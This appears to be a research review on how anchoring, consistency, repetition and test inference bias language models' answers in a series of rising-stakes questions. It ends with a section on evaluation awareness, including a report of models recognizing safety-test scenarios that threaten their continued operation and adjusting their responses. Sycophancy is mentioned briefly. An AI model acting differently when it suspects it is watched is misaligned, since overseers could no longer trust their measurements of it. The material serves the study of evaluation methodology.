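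The bias appears even at m = 1, where the bird remembers only the last reward from each key. In the simulations, slower learning usually makes the bias larger, because the bird keeps reacting to delays that have since changed. The bias needs noisy choices, since a bird that always picked the better key would give the right answer.

The animal data only partly fit the prediction. When the two rewards were identical, most experiments with this kind of adjustment found a bias in the predicted direction. In one 1984 experiment, the delay settled about 15 percent too high. But two later experiments with nearly the same procedure found the opposite bias in almost every animal, which none of the simulated birds showed.

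The memory part of the account does not apply to a language model. The model's weights don't change between questions, it receives no rewards, and each question states the stakes, so it has nothing to learn by trial and error. The earlier text in a shared conversation could serve as a kind of memory, but the updating rule would describe it poorly. Under that rule, each new reward multiplies the first one's influence by 1 − m, whereas the first amount in a conversation stays in the context word for word. Anchoring to the first amount would also require a memory that gives more weight to early amounts, but the rule gives more weight to recent ones.

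Choices are still noisy, so a staircase of fresh queries can be biased even without carryover. For example, with a = −8 and b = 2, a staircase over the usual six levels of the confidence dilemma spends 44 percent of its time in the long run at $10,000, 25 percent each at $1,000 and $100,000, and most of the rest at $100 and $1 million. The average exponent of ten is almost exactly 4, the correct answer, but the average in dollars is about $65,000. Someone who compared that dollar figure with the result of a rising series might blame anchoring or some other carryover for a discrepancy caused by averaging dollars instead of exponents.

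### Numbers that move a model's estimates

Most experiments on anchoring in language models concern numerical estimates. A researcher shows the model a number, asks for a quantity, and measures how far the estimate follows the number. The usual measure is the *anchoring index*,

(estimate after high number − estimate after low number) / (high number − low number)

which is 0 if the number has no influence and 1 if the estimate moves by as much as the number does. If people behave as Herriges and Shogren proposed, the index equals their γ.

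In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) gave high and low hints to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In 151 of 162 comparisons, the answers differed in the same direction as the hints. These models are old, but the experiment showed that anchoring was common.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, used 60 questions in which the number came in an earlier turn, as it does in a stakes series. For example, they first asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, let the model answer "higher" or "lower", and then asked for the actual number in the same conversation. For another 40 questions, they put an irrelevant number in the same prompt as the question, such as the number on which a slot machine had stopped. They asked every question 100 times per condition. They counted a question in the first set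 as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index exceeded 0.4. They counted a question in the second set as anchored if the irrelevant number changed the answers by a statistically significant amount and by more than 20 percent on average. The table shows six of their eleven models.

| Model | Index, number in earlier turn | Questions anchored, earlier turn | Questions anchored, irrelevant number in same prompt |
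|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

Human subjects typically score between 0.4 and 0.6 on the index, so the two reasoning models were less anchored than people but still noticeably anchored. The index may be somewhat too high for every model, because Huang and colleagues ignored its sign, so random differences in either direction counted as positive scores.

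The number in the earlier turn had more influence than the one in the same prompt, but the table doesn't show that its placement in an earlier turn was the reason. The model had to compare the earlier number with the quantity it later estimated, while the number in the same prompt came from an unrelated slot machine. The model's own answer of "higher" or "lower" was also in the history and may have influenced its estimate. Huang and colleagues tested this on six of the two-turn questions in Llama 3.1 8B by disrupting the model's internal activations and restoring them one piece at a time. Restoring the activations at the model's own answer made almost no difference. Restoring them at the number and at the words "higher" and "lower" in the question had more effect, mainly in the early layers.

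Telling a model to think carefully before answering didn't help. On the two-turn questions, the share of anchored questions stayed at 38 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and rose slightly for Qwen2.5 7B. Asking the model to set a standard for its answer first, and then answer by it, cut the share from 38 to 19 percent for Llama and from 43 to 35 percent for Qwen. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a seller agent open a price negotiation with an anchoring offer, and also found that reasoning models were less susceptible. A buyer can learn something from the opening price about what the seller will accept, so part of the anchoring effect may be good bargaining.

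### What the model already knows

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested much newer models on 50 factual quantities. Each question was a fresh query that included a number 1.5 times too high or too low. The prompt attributed the same number either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable source. With random numbers, the average anchoring index, computed on a logarithmic scale, was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model. It was 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a small model run without reasoning, so its estimates moved almost as far as the random numbers did. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one cut Qwen's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.20.

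The low scores don't show that newer models have stopped anchoring. In a preliminary round, Jhang found that GPT-6.1 Sol could already recall too many of the true values for a proper test, since a model that can recall the answer doesn't need to rely on a hint. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b had a median index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions. On questions about invented quantities, the median was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the number in the prompt. The paper notes that this may be perfectly rational, since that number was the only information available.

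The confidence dilemma falls between these extremes. The model can't recall the right price for a confidence as it could the height of a mountain, but it has more to go on than the first amount, since every question states the dilemma in full and the model may have firm views about secrecy. How sure the model is may matter more than what it knows. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), earlier research by Owusu and Feldman found that models resist anchors when they are confidently wrong and follow them when they are unsure, even if their own answer is right. If stakes questions work the same way, anchoring would be weakest at $100 and $10 million, where the answer is hardly in doubt, and strongest around the switch point, the part of the curve the researcher wants to measure.

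A small effect can also go undetected when a model always gives the same answer. In *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, a pricing experiment, the index was 13 percent for GPT-4o and 6 percent for GPT-4.5, while the other models gave identical answers in every condition. The probabilities those models assigned to possible answers may still have shifted without changing the most likely answer. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities after a low number with those after a high one. Researchers can do this whenever they have access to the probabilities.

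These experiments make anchoring a serious possibility in a series of questions with rising stakes, especially with small models. But they measured estimates of quantities and prices, and the effect may not extend to decisions such as whether to break a confidence.

### Changing only the first amount

The decisive test for the confidence dilemma is the pair of conversations from the start of this section. One asks about $1 and then $10,000, and the other asks about $100 and then $10,000, with the same wording throughout. Both starting amounts are low so that the model gives the same first answer in nearly every run. If one conversation started at $100 and the other at $1 million, the model would usually hold at $100 and yield at $1 million, and the researcher couldn't separate the effect of the first amount from the effect of the first answer. On the invented curve, the model yields in fewer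 than 2 percent of runs at $100 and almost never at $1, so the researcher can discard those few runs. If the model answers in one word, the remaining conversations differ only in the first amount.

If γ is 0.3, and ignoring the effect of the earlier hold, the model would yield at $10,000 in 92 percent of conversations that start at $1 and 77 percent of those that start at $100. About 90 conversations of each kind would give an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference. Without anchoring, the two rates should be equal, even if the earlier hold strongly affects both.

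A second pair of conversations can test whether the model is drawing a legitimate inference from the first amount. These conversations add a statement, as Jhang did, that a random-number generator produced that amount. If the gap between the $1 and $100 conversations then closes, the model was probably treating the first amount as information about the user's situation. The statement should appear in both conversations because it might also reveal to the model that it is in an experiment.

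In a conversation of two questions, the first amount is also the most recent one before the final question. The researcher can separate the effect of coming first from the effect of being recent by placing unrelated questions between the opening $1 or $100 and the final $10,000. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) uses a similar design for factual estimates, moving a number through eight positions among filler sentences. Filler is safer than further amounts from the series. If a $1,000 question came in between, the model's answer to it might already depend on the starting amount and could then influence the answer at $10,000.

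## Staying consistent with earlier answers

The test for anchoring keeps the first answer the same and changes the first amount. To measure the effect of the answer itself, a researcher must keep the first amount the same and change the first answer. Suppose two conversations both ask about $1,000 and then about $10,000. At $1,000, the language model says it would keep the secret in the first conversation and disclose it in the second. If it then keeps the secret at $10,000 more often in the first conversation, that is a *consistency effect*, carryover in which the model's earlier choice makes the same choice more likely.

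On the invented curve, the model discloses at $1,000 in only 12 percent of runs. The experimenter can write the answer into the model's earlier turn, called a *forced answer*, instead of waiting for those runs. If the pull c in the logit model is 0.8, as before, the model yields at $10,000 in 69 percent of runs after a forced yield and in 31 percent after a forced hold.

That gap could have different causes. The model might only be repeating a word, since once the conversation contains "Would you disclose it?" and "No", another "No" is a likely continuation whatever the next question is about. Or the model might be staying consistent with its own choice, in which case the effect should depend on whether it treats the earlier answer as its own. Or it might be applying a principle, for instance that a promise outweighs a moderate sum of money, which covers $10,000 as well as $1,000. Repetition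 would be a measurement error, but a principle might be what the researcher wants to study.

The language model experiments that bear on this used opinion questions, city latitudes, trivia and harmful requests. None of them used a stakes series.

### One forced word

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Marcus Armstrong forced answers in 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. The experiment covered 120 subjects, such as chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians, with six yes/no questions for each kind of subject. Every question followed each of the other five about the same subject, which gave 3,600 ordered pairs. In the system prompt, Armstrong told the model to answer in one word, as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. The first question came next, followed by a forced Yes or No and then the second question.

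The two conversations in each comparison differed in exactly one token, so that token must have caused any difference in the second answer. Armstrong measured the difference as

coupling = log-odds of Yes after a forced Yes − log-odds of Yes after a forced No

A positive coupling means the second answer moved in the same direction as the first. In 21 of the 22 models, the forced word changed the probability of a second Yes by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. The table shows eight of the models. "Base" means the model had not yet been trained as a chat assistant.

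| Model | Average change in probability of Yes | Pairs with positive coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 71 points | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 15 points | 93% |
| Mistral 7B, chat version | 9 points | 48% |
| Qwen3 4B, base | 7 points | 74% |
| Qwen3 4B, chat version | 17 points | 52% |
| Qwen3 4B, later chat version | 17 points | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 points | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 points | 36% |

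In 15 of the 19 chat models, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling. After a forced Yes, these models became less likely to say Yes to most of the other questions about the same subject. If they had simply repeated the last word, every coupling would have been positive, as it was in Qwen3 0.6B.

Some of these negative couplings are consistent in meaning. Someone who calls a tomato a fruit has a reason to deny that it is a vegetable, and someone who calls chess a sport might deny that it is mainly a hobby. But meaning can't be the whole explanation. When Armstrong told the later Qwen3 4B chat version that it was a helpful assistant rather than a survey respondent, the share of positive couplings rose from 12 to 81 percent, even though the questions and forced answers were the same.

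Armstrong also looked at how the models represent the forced answer internally. For each token, a model keeps a long list of numbers that it updates from layer to layer. Subtracting the list at a forced No from the list at a forced Yes gives a direction in the space of possible lists. The directions for different questions had a large component in common, even when one question was about chess and the other about politicians.

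Removing this common direction while the model was answering, by fixing the component along it at its average value in ordinary text, left at most 17 percent of the coupling in any model. Removing a random direction from the chat models left between 75 and 106 percent. So the models record a Yes or a No in much the same form whatever the topic, and the second answer depends on that record.

The second question mainly determines whether the second answer goes along with the record or against it. Armstrong pushed the models a fixed distance along the common direction, as if the earlier answer had been more of a Yes. In the three base models, the second answer moved the opposite way on 0 to 21 percent of questions. The range was 14 to 49 percent in their chat versions, and the figure was 96 percent in the later Qwen3 4B version. The response to this push predicted the coupling in 19 of the 20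 models tested, while the strength of the record left by the first question hardly predicted it. Chat training therefore seems to change how models use an earlier answer, though only three matched pairs of models support the comparison.

These results only hint at which way carryover would go in a stakes series. The more similar the directions of two questions were, the more positive their coupling tended to be, with rank correlations from 0.43 to 0.85 across the models. The questions in the confidence dilemma differ only in an amount, so their directions should be very similar. If the relation extends to such questions, most models would show assimilation. The reversal in Qwen3 4B is a reason not to count on this, and also a reason to use the same system prompt in a shared conversation as in the fresh queries.

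Even with open models, removing the common direction isn't a reliable way to get clean answers out of a shared conversation. In the less damaging version of the procedure, which leaves the first token unchanged, 16 of the 19 chat models gave the same answer as before to at least 90 percent of questions asked on their own, but two small Qwen3 models changed 34 and 40 percent of those answers. Removing the direction evidently also removes part of a model's general tendency to say Yes, which a researcher measuring switch points would want to keep.

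Armstrong calls the effect self-commitment, but the evidence doesn't quite support that name. The forced Yes or No always appeared as the model's own answer, never as somebody else's, so we can't tell whether it matters who gave it.

### What repetition alone can do

Most of these models did more than repeat a word, but repetition is the simplest explanation and it is worth knowing how much it could account for. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, works this out for a pair of yes/no questions. With probability r, the respondent repeats the first answer. Otherwise, the respondent answers the second question as if nobody had asked the first. The chance of a Yes to the second question is then

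r · P(Yes to the first question) + (1 − r) · P(Yes to the second question, asked alone)

so each question moves towards the other when it comes second.

A 1997 Gallup poll shows the pattern in people. Fifty percent of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57 percent did when asked about him after Al Gore. For Gore, the figure fell from 68 percent when he came first to 60 percent when he came second. With r = 0.4, the formula gives 57 percent for Clinton and 61 percent for Gore when each is asked about second. Respondents could therefore produce this order effect by sometimes repeating their last answer, without comparing the two politicians.

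The people in the poll may not have been trying to stay consistent with their earlier answers. If they had been, order effects in surveys should generally be larger when the two questions get more different answers on their own. But Kang cites earlier research on 72 sets of human data, in which the size of the effect was almost unrelated to that difference (a correlation of 0.04).

In a stakes series, repetition would look very much like a considered reluctance to change one's mind. If a model repeated its previous answer with probability 0.3 and otherwise answered at the fresh yield rates of the confidence dilemma, its switch point would be near $22,000 in rising order and near $4,600 in falling order, even though the repetition has nothing to do with promises or money.

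A researcher can test for repetition by reversing the later question so that the same answer means the opposite choice. For example, the $1,000 question could be "Would you disclose it?" and the $10,000 question "Would you keep it secret?" After a forced No to the first, repetition favours another No, which now means disclosing. A model that defends its earlier choice or follows a principle should tend to answer Yes, which means keeping the secret.

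Kang ran a related test in which a language model answered pairs of survey questions with the letters A and B, then answered each pair again with the letters swapped. For one pair, the changes caused by question order totaled 146 percentage points across the two questions with one assignment of letters and 3 with the other. If the model had only been staying consistent with the opinions it had already given, swapping the letters should have made no difference. However, Kang tested only one model, the later Qwen3 4B chat version, whose couplings reversed with the system prompt.

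### Answers that hardly vary

In the same experiment, the model's answers varied little, which makes these effects hard to measure. A population of people might split 60 to 40 on the questions, but the model gave almost the same answer every time. Kang read the probabilities of the two answers directly from the model and counted a pair of questions as saturated if more than half of those readings were above 99 percent for one answer. This was true of 17 of 18 pairs when the model had to evaluate the questions directly, and of 7 of 8 when it played a survey respondent.

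Question order could change the model's answer even when the model was almost certain. In one pair of newly written questions, the model was almost certain of No when a question was asked first and almost certain of Yes when it was asked second, a rise of 99 percentage points in the probability of Yes.

Carryover can also be hidden by saturation, when an answer's probability is already close to 100 percent. When Armstrong's chat models were asked the second question alone, about two thirds of their answers had a probability of at least 99 percent. Suppose a forced answer shifts the log-odds by 1.6, the gap between a forced yield and a forced hold in the example above. Near the switch point, that shift could change the yield rate from 69 to 31 percent. But it would lower a probability of 99.9 percent only to 99.5 percent, and 50 runs would probably show no change.

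A saturated model's response curve therefore looks like a step. Earlier answers may influence the model at every stakes level, but they visibly change its choice only near the point where it switches answers. If the levels are a factor of ten apart, that point may fall between two of them. The researcher would then find the same answers in rising order, in falling order and in fresh queries, and conclude that earlier answers have no effect. Adding levels around the switch helps, as does comparing log-odds instead of counting answers, if the model's provider makes the probabilities available.

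### Whose answer it was

The best evidence that models defend their own choices comes from factual questions. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. In a second message, they gave the model advice from a fictitious language model and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it, or was blank. The model could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx".

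Gemma 3 12B, the main model, answered 2,000 questions in each condition. Its final answer differed from its first in 32.5 percent of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1 percent when it was visible. When the advice was blank, Gemma never changed a visible answer, and GPT-4o changed 0.7 percent of visible answers and 35.2 percent of hidden ones. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although a model's own guess adds no information about a city's latitude. Kumaran and colleagues call this a *choice-supportive bias*, a term from research on people, who tend to think better of an option once they have picked it.

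They tested several simpler explanations, including blind copying. They asked the model which of two numbers was even, which it could always answer correctly, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5 percent of the wrong answers and 8.8 percent of the right ones, so it was still using the question. It may still have a weaker tendency to repeat itself, because knowing the right answer to such an easy question can override that tendency. At the switch point of a stakes series, the model has no clear preference, so even a weak tendency to repeat is enough to determine its answer.

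In the control most relevant to a consistency effect, Kumaran and colleagues attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2 percent of cases when it was visible and 31.3 percent when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference. Seeing the answer no longer made the model stick to it, which is hard to explain by token repetition or a pull towards whatever answer came first. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency.

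The conclusion is somewhat weaker because the new message also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown, whereas the original message included nothing about Gemma's own accuracy. Gemma may have discounted the answer because of that warning, not because another model wrote it. Including the same sentence about accuracy in both messages would settle this.

A larger difference from a stakes series is that Gemma answered the same question twice, and the question had a correct answer. In the confidence dilemma, disclosing at $10,000 does not contradict keeping the secret at $1,000, so the bias may well be weaker. Researchers can still easily copy the attribution control by presenting the $1,000 answer once as the model's own and once as another assistant's, then asking about $10,000 each time. If only the answer presented as the model's own has an effect, repetition is not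 the cause.

The series could also push a model away from its earlier answers, producing contrast. When advice contradicted a hidden first answer, Gemma's confidence fell 2.58 times as far as probability theory would justify. A model might overreact in the same way if it took the next question as a sign that the user disliked its last answer.

### Longer conversations

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied conversations closer in length to a stakes series, which has more than two questions. They tested whether a model was more likely to repeat a behaviour it had just shown, looking at three behaviours: giving false answers to trivia questions, refusing harmful requests, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They ordered the questions so that each was similar in content to the one before, and ran 100 conversations for every combination of model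 and dataset.

Their measure adds the probability of repeating the behaviour to the probability of repeating its absence. If the previous answer makes no difference, the sum is 1. The amount above 1 is the difference the previous answer makes. In one set of harmful requests, for example, models refused 89 percent of the time after a refusal and 30 percent of the time after a compliant answer, a difference of 59 points.

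We can't tell from this number how much the refusal itself contributed. Neighbouring questions were similar, so a request that deserved a refusal tended to follow another that did, and even a model with no memory of the conversation would show the same pattern. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, most of the persistence disappeared. They take this to mean that carryover needs a coherent topic, but the result is equally consistent with the similarity of the questions having caused the persistence.

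They also ran a better test, on Llama 3.1 8B only, that compared answers to the same question after different previous answers. The table shows how much difference the previous answer made in each version, in percentage points.

| Behaviour | Similar questions in a row (average of three open models) | Same question, different previous answer (Llama 3.1 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| False answers, Natural Questions | 13 | 3 |
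| False answers, TriviaQA | 12 | 3 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 57 | 17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 59 | 5 |
| Sycophancy, user is right | 33 | 20 |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong | 14 | 13 |

Conversation history still has an effect, but a much smaller one for refusals, which had seemed the most persistent behaviour. Part of this drop could come from comparing one model with an average of three. Even the smaller effects may not be due to the previous answer alone, because the model always gave its most probable answer. It could have answered the previous question differently only if something earlier in the conversation was also different. Forcing the previous answer while keeping the earlier conversation the same would remove that doubt.

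The refusal figures are especially relevant here because a model that keeps a secret is refusing to disclose it. Based on the second column, a previous refusal might shift the next answer by 5 to 17 points, but these requests were for harmful content and did not involve weighing a promise against money.

Simhi and colleagues also found that the most recent answer had the most influence, while the answers two and three turns back had a smaller influence in the same direction. The logit model counts only the latest answer, so it omits the effect of earlier ones. Five holds in a row probably influence the next answer more than one does. Results for two closed models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, were broadly similar to those for the open models, but the closed models were tested only on the version with similar questions.

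### Is consistency an error?

There is a serious argument that some of the influence of earlier answers is good reasoning, although all of it has so far counted as a fault in the measurement. Suppose the model has kept the secret at $1,000 and the next question is about $2,000.

1. The two questions describe the same promise and the same people, and differ only in the size of the loss.
2. Anyone who decides two cases differently should be able to point to a difference that justifies it.
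3. By keeping the secret at $1,000, the model has judged that the promise outweighs a loss of that size.
4. Another $1,000 is too small a difference to overturn that judgment.

The model's earlier answer therefore gives it a reason to keep the secret at $2,000, and a fresh query would remove that reason. On this view, the shared conversation gives the better measurement because it shows the model's judgment with all its commitments in place.

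Consistency is also useful in practice. According to research on human perception cited by Kumaran and colleagues, committing to a choice saves the effort of keeping every possibility open and simplifies planning, since most actions can't be undone. Armstrong warns that removing the influence of earlier answers may be undesirable in tasks that need consistency across turns. For example, a user could reasonably complain if an assistant promised secrecy in one message and went back on the promise in the next because of a trivial difference.

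The fourth premise is the weak point of the argument. It sounds as plausible at $2,000 or $3,000 as at $1,000, but applying it 9,999 times leads the model to keep the secret even when that costs the third person $10 million. It also works in reverse. If the model discloses at $10 million, then $1,000 less is too small a difference to matter, and the same number of steps leads to disclosure over $1,000. (Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the heap of sand that never stops being a heap as someone removes one grain at a time.) The premise must fail somewhere, but the argument doesn't show where. A model that follows the premise for as long as it can will switch late whether the stakes rise or fall, which is hysteresis.

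Consistency requires the answers to be *monotone*, meaning that a model that yields at one amount also yields at every larger one. If a promise outweighs $1,000, it also outweighs $100, but it may not outweigh $2,000, because a larger loss can justify a different answer. In a rising series, then, earlier holds never require the model to hold again. Consistency constrains the model only after it first yields in a rising series, or first holds in a falling one, and it must then give the same answer for the rest of the series. Monotone answers can switch at any amount, so the requirement doesn't support a switch point that depends on where the series began.

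A defender of consistency can still argue, more modestly, that the model's values may not be precise enough to fix a single cutoff. Perhaps the promise clearly outweighs $1,000 and clearly doesn't outweigh $100,000, but either answer is reasonable for amounts in between. The model has to set a cutoff somewhere in that range, and it does nothing wrong by using its earlier answers to choose one, much as a court follows a precedent that could reasonably have gone the other way.

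This seems right. If the model switches at $25,000 in rising order and $4,000 in falling order, the two figures might mark the ends of the open range, and reporting the range would be more honest than reporting one number. But the claim doesn't excuse carryover in general. The description of an open question with a sensible precedent fits poorly when a model is nearly certain of one answer in a fresh query and nearly certain of the opposite after an unrelated or equally arbitrary start, as happened in Kang's experiment. Even inside the range, whether the third person hears about a threatened loss of $20,000 still depends on whether the user happened to ask about smaller sums first.

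A researcher could also use the requirement that answers be monotone to test whether the model is applying a principle or repeating its earlier answer. The researcher forces an answer at $1,000 or at $100,000 and then asks about $10,000.

| Forced earlier answer | Monotone answers require, at $10,000 | Repetition favours, at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold at $1,000 | nothing | holding |
| Yield at $1,000 | yielding | yielding |
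| Hold at $100,000 | holding | holding |
| Yield at $100,000 | nothing | yielding |

The first and last rows can distinguish the two explanations. They are also the situations that arise in an ordinary rising or falling series. If the model is only keeping its answers in order, the forced answers in these rows should have no effect. If it is repeating itself or defending its earlier choices, they should shift the answer just as the forced answers in the other rows do.

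The right baseline for each row is a conversation with the same earlier question but the answer blanked out, as in Kumaran's hidden condition. A fresh query would also lack the earlier amount, so anchoring on that amount could explain the difference. The two middle rows need some caution because they force answers that the model would give in only about 12 percent of runs, and the model may disown an answer that looks like a mistake. Gemma did so in about three quarters of cases when the experimenters made it appear to have called an odd number even.

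## Inferring a test from the sequence of questions

Blanking out a model's earlier answers, as Kumaran's team did, still leaves the earlier questions in the context. By the third question of the confidence dilemma, the context contains the same story three times, with the amount changed from $100 to $1,000 to $10,000. Few real users write like that, and the model may infer that someone is testing whether the amount changes its answer. *Test inference* is the model's conclusion, drawn from the questions, that it is being evaluated.

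Test inference causes carryover only if the model recognizes that it is being evaluated and changes its choice as a result. These two steps need separate evidence, because a model could recognize the test and still answer as it otherwise would have. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) also distinguishes recognizing a test from mentioning it. A sentence such as "This appears to be a test" in a model's written reasoning is good evidence of recognition, but the absence of such a sentence is only weak evidence that the model did not recognize the test.

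The language model evidence comes from personality questionnaires, survey vignettes and safety tests. None of it comes from a stakes series.

### What a series reveals

A single question about a $10,000 loss could come from a worried user. The demand for a one-word answer suggests otherwise, but it does so even when each question is asked in a new conversation. Only a series shows that the wording never changes, that one number increases tenfold each time, and that the user doesn't react to the answers, whereas someone who feared for a friend's savings would argue with an assistant that had just refused to help.

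A short calculation gives an idea of how fast the evidence could build up. Suppose the model puts the probability of a test at 20 percent after one question, and each repetition is four times as likely to come from a researcher as from an ordinary user. Both numbers are invented. After k repetitions,

odds of a test = (odds after the first question) × 4^k

The probability then rises from 20 percent to 50, 80, 94, 98 and finally over 99 percent at the sixth question. Most of the rise happens by the fourth. If the first question had put the probability at 90 percent, the second would raise it to 97 percent and the rest of the series could add almost nothing.

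### Personality questions in groups

The best-known evidence that the number of questions matters comes from *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024). Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave eight models, all now old, a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. They split the items into groups of different sizes and started a new session for each group. GPT-4 scored 3.00 out of 5 on extraversion and 2.87 on neuroticism when it saw one item at a time, and 3.74 and 2.02 when it saw 20 at a time. Across the five traits, its answers moved towards the socially desirable end by an average of 0.82 points, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

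All eight models showed the effect. The table gives the average shift when the group grew from one item to ten.

| Model | Shift, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.18 |

Salecha and colleagues also asked models where the questions came from. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. PaLM 2 did so 55 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 45 percent. In another condition, the prompt told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey. This shifted its answers about as much as showing it five questions at once, even when the prompt contained only one question. Consistency with neighbouring answers cannot explain the shift in the single-question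 case, because the model had no other answers to match.

The shift persisted through paraphrasing, shuffling and changes in temperature. Rewriting the items so that agreement meant the opposite reduced it to 0.54 standard deviations, which suggests that part of it came from a tendency to agree.

Salecha and colleagues plausibly conclude that models adjust their answers when they infer that they are being evaluated. But a model could recognize a personality survey without believing that anyone will judge its answers. GPT-4's scores on isolated questions were all fairly close to 3, the neutral midpoint. Perhaps it answered those questions as an AI system with no personality to report, and the longer survey, or the label, led it to answer as a pleasant person would. The size of the shift also doesn't closely match how often a model recognized the survey. Claude 3 recognized it twice as often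 as GPT-3.5, yet Claude 3 Haiku's answers shifted less (the recognition figure may be for the larger Opus model).

The study also presented all the items in a group in one prompt rather than over several turns of a conversation, so it can't show whether the effect builds up from one turn to the next.

### Desirable answers in newer models

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tested nine more recent models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 invented people with known personalities and filled in the questionnaire twice, once honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, every model's scores on all five traits shifted in the desirable direction under the second condition, and all 45 differences were statistically significant.

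Okada and colleagues then paired statements that were almost equally desirable and asked the models which fitted better. Only 4 of the 45 differences remained significant, but the personality scores became somewhat less accurate. The models had been told to fake, so the experiment shows that they can identify the answers people approve of, but it doesn't test whether they drift towards those answers unprompted.

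In a stakes series, this pairing would work at only one part of the scale, because whether people approve more of holding or yielding probably depends on the amount. Even if a researcher found a dilemma in which both seemed equally respectable at one amount, they would not seem so at others. Most people would disapprove of breaking a confidence to save someone $100, and of keeping it while that person loses $10 million.

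Models can give socially desirable answers without inferring that they are being tested. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave the same short descriptions of people (vignettes) to eleven models and to about 500 human respondents per task. In one task, respondents took the role of a landlord and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. The human respondents rated trans women 0.21 points below men who were not trans. The chat version of Llama 3.1 70B rated them 0.05 points above, whereas its base version rated them 0.18 points below. Social scientists use vignettes because they disguise the purpose of a survey and so make people's answers more honest. The disguise evidently didn't prevent socially desirable answers from the chat models, which still showed stereotypes in a separate question-answering test.

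Weeber and colleagues suspect that training has taught the models to respond favourably to certain words, though they didn't test this directly. If they are right, a word like "confidential" could trigger a trained response without the model inferring that it is being evaluated. That response would be as strong in a fresh query as at the sixth question, unless repetition strengthened it.

### Finding out whether a model suspects a test

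The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognize an evaluation is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts of 413 evaluations and 333 real interactions, and asked several questions about each, such as whether it served a practical purpose or measured performance. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a random evaluation gets a higher suspicion score than a random real interaction. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones, so models released since are unlikely to be worse at recognizing evaluations.

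These figures measure what a model can recognize when asked, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. The question itself may also arouse suspicion. In a side experiment, six models gave real coding sessions an average suspicion score of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers also depend heavily on the wording. On two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never identified a test when asked about the motive behind the interaction, but nearly always did when asked about its origin. A researcher who asks a model whether a stakes series looks like a test, and gets a yes, should therefore ask it the same question about some real conversations.

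Reading a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test avoids prompting that suspicion, but the reported rates vary widely. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, collected 3,000 answers to an honesty benchmark from each of six open models. At most 0.2 percent of any model's answers showed explicit awareness of a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found an extremely low rate in frontier models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives a rate of 10 to 15 percent in behavioural audits, while Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which the rate rose from 20 to 80 percent over the model's training. The same model can evidently have very different rates on different tests.

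The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports results from Neo Research, which put models in stories where something threatened their goals or continued operation. Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent, GLM 5.1 scored 39 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17 percent. The scores cover cases where a model both recognized the scenario and adjusted its response, so they combine recognition and adjustment, which need separate evidence here.

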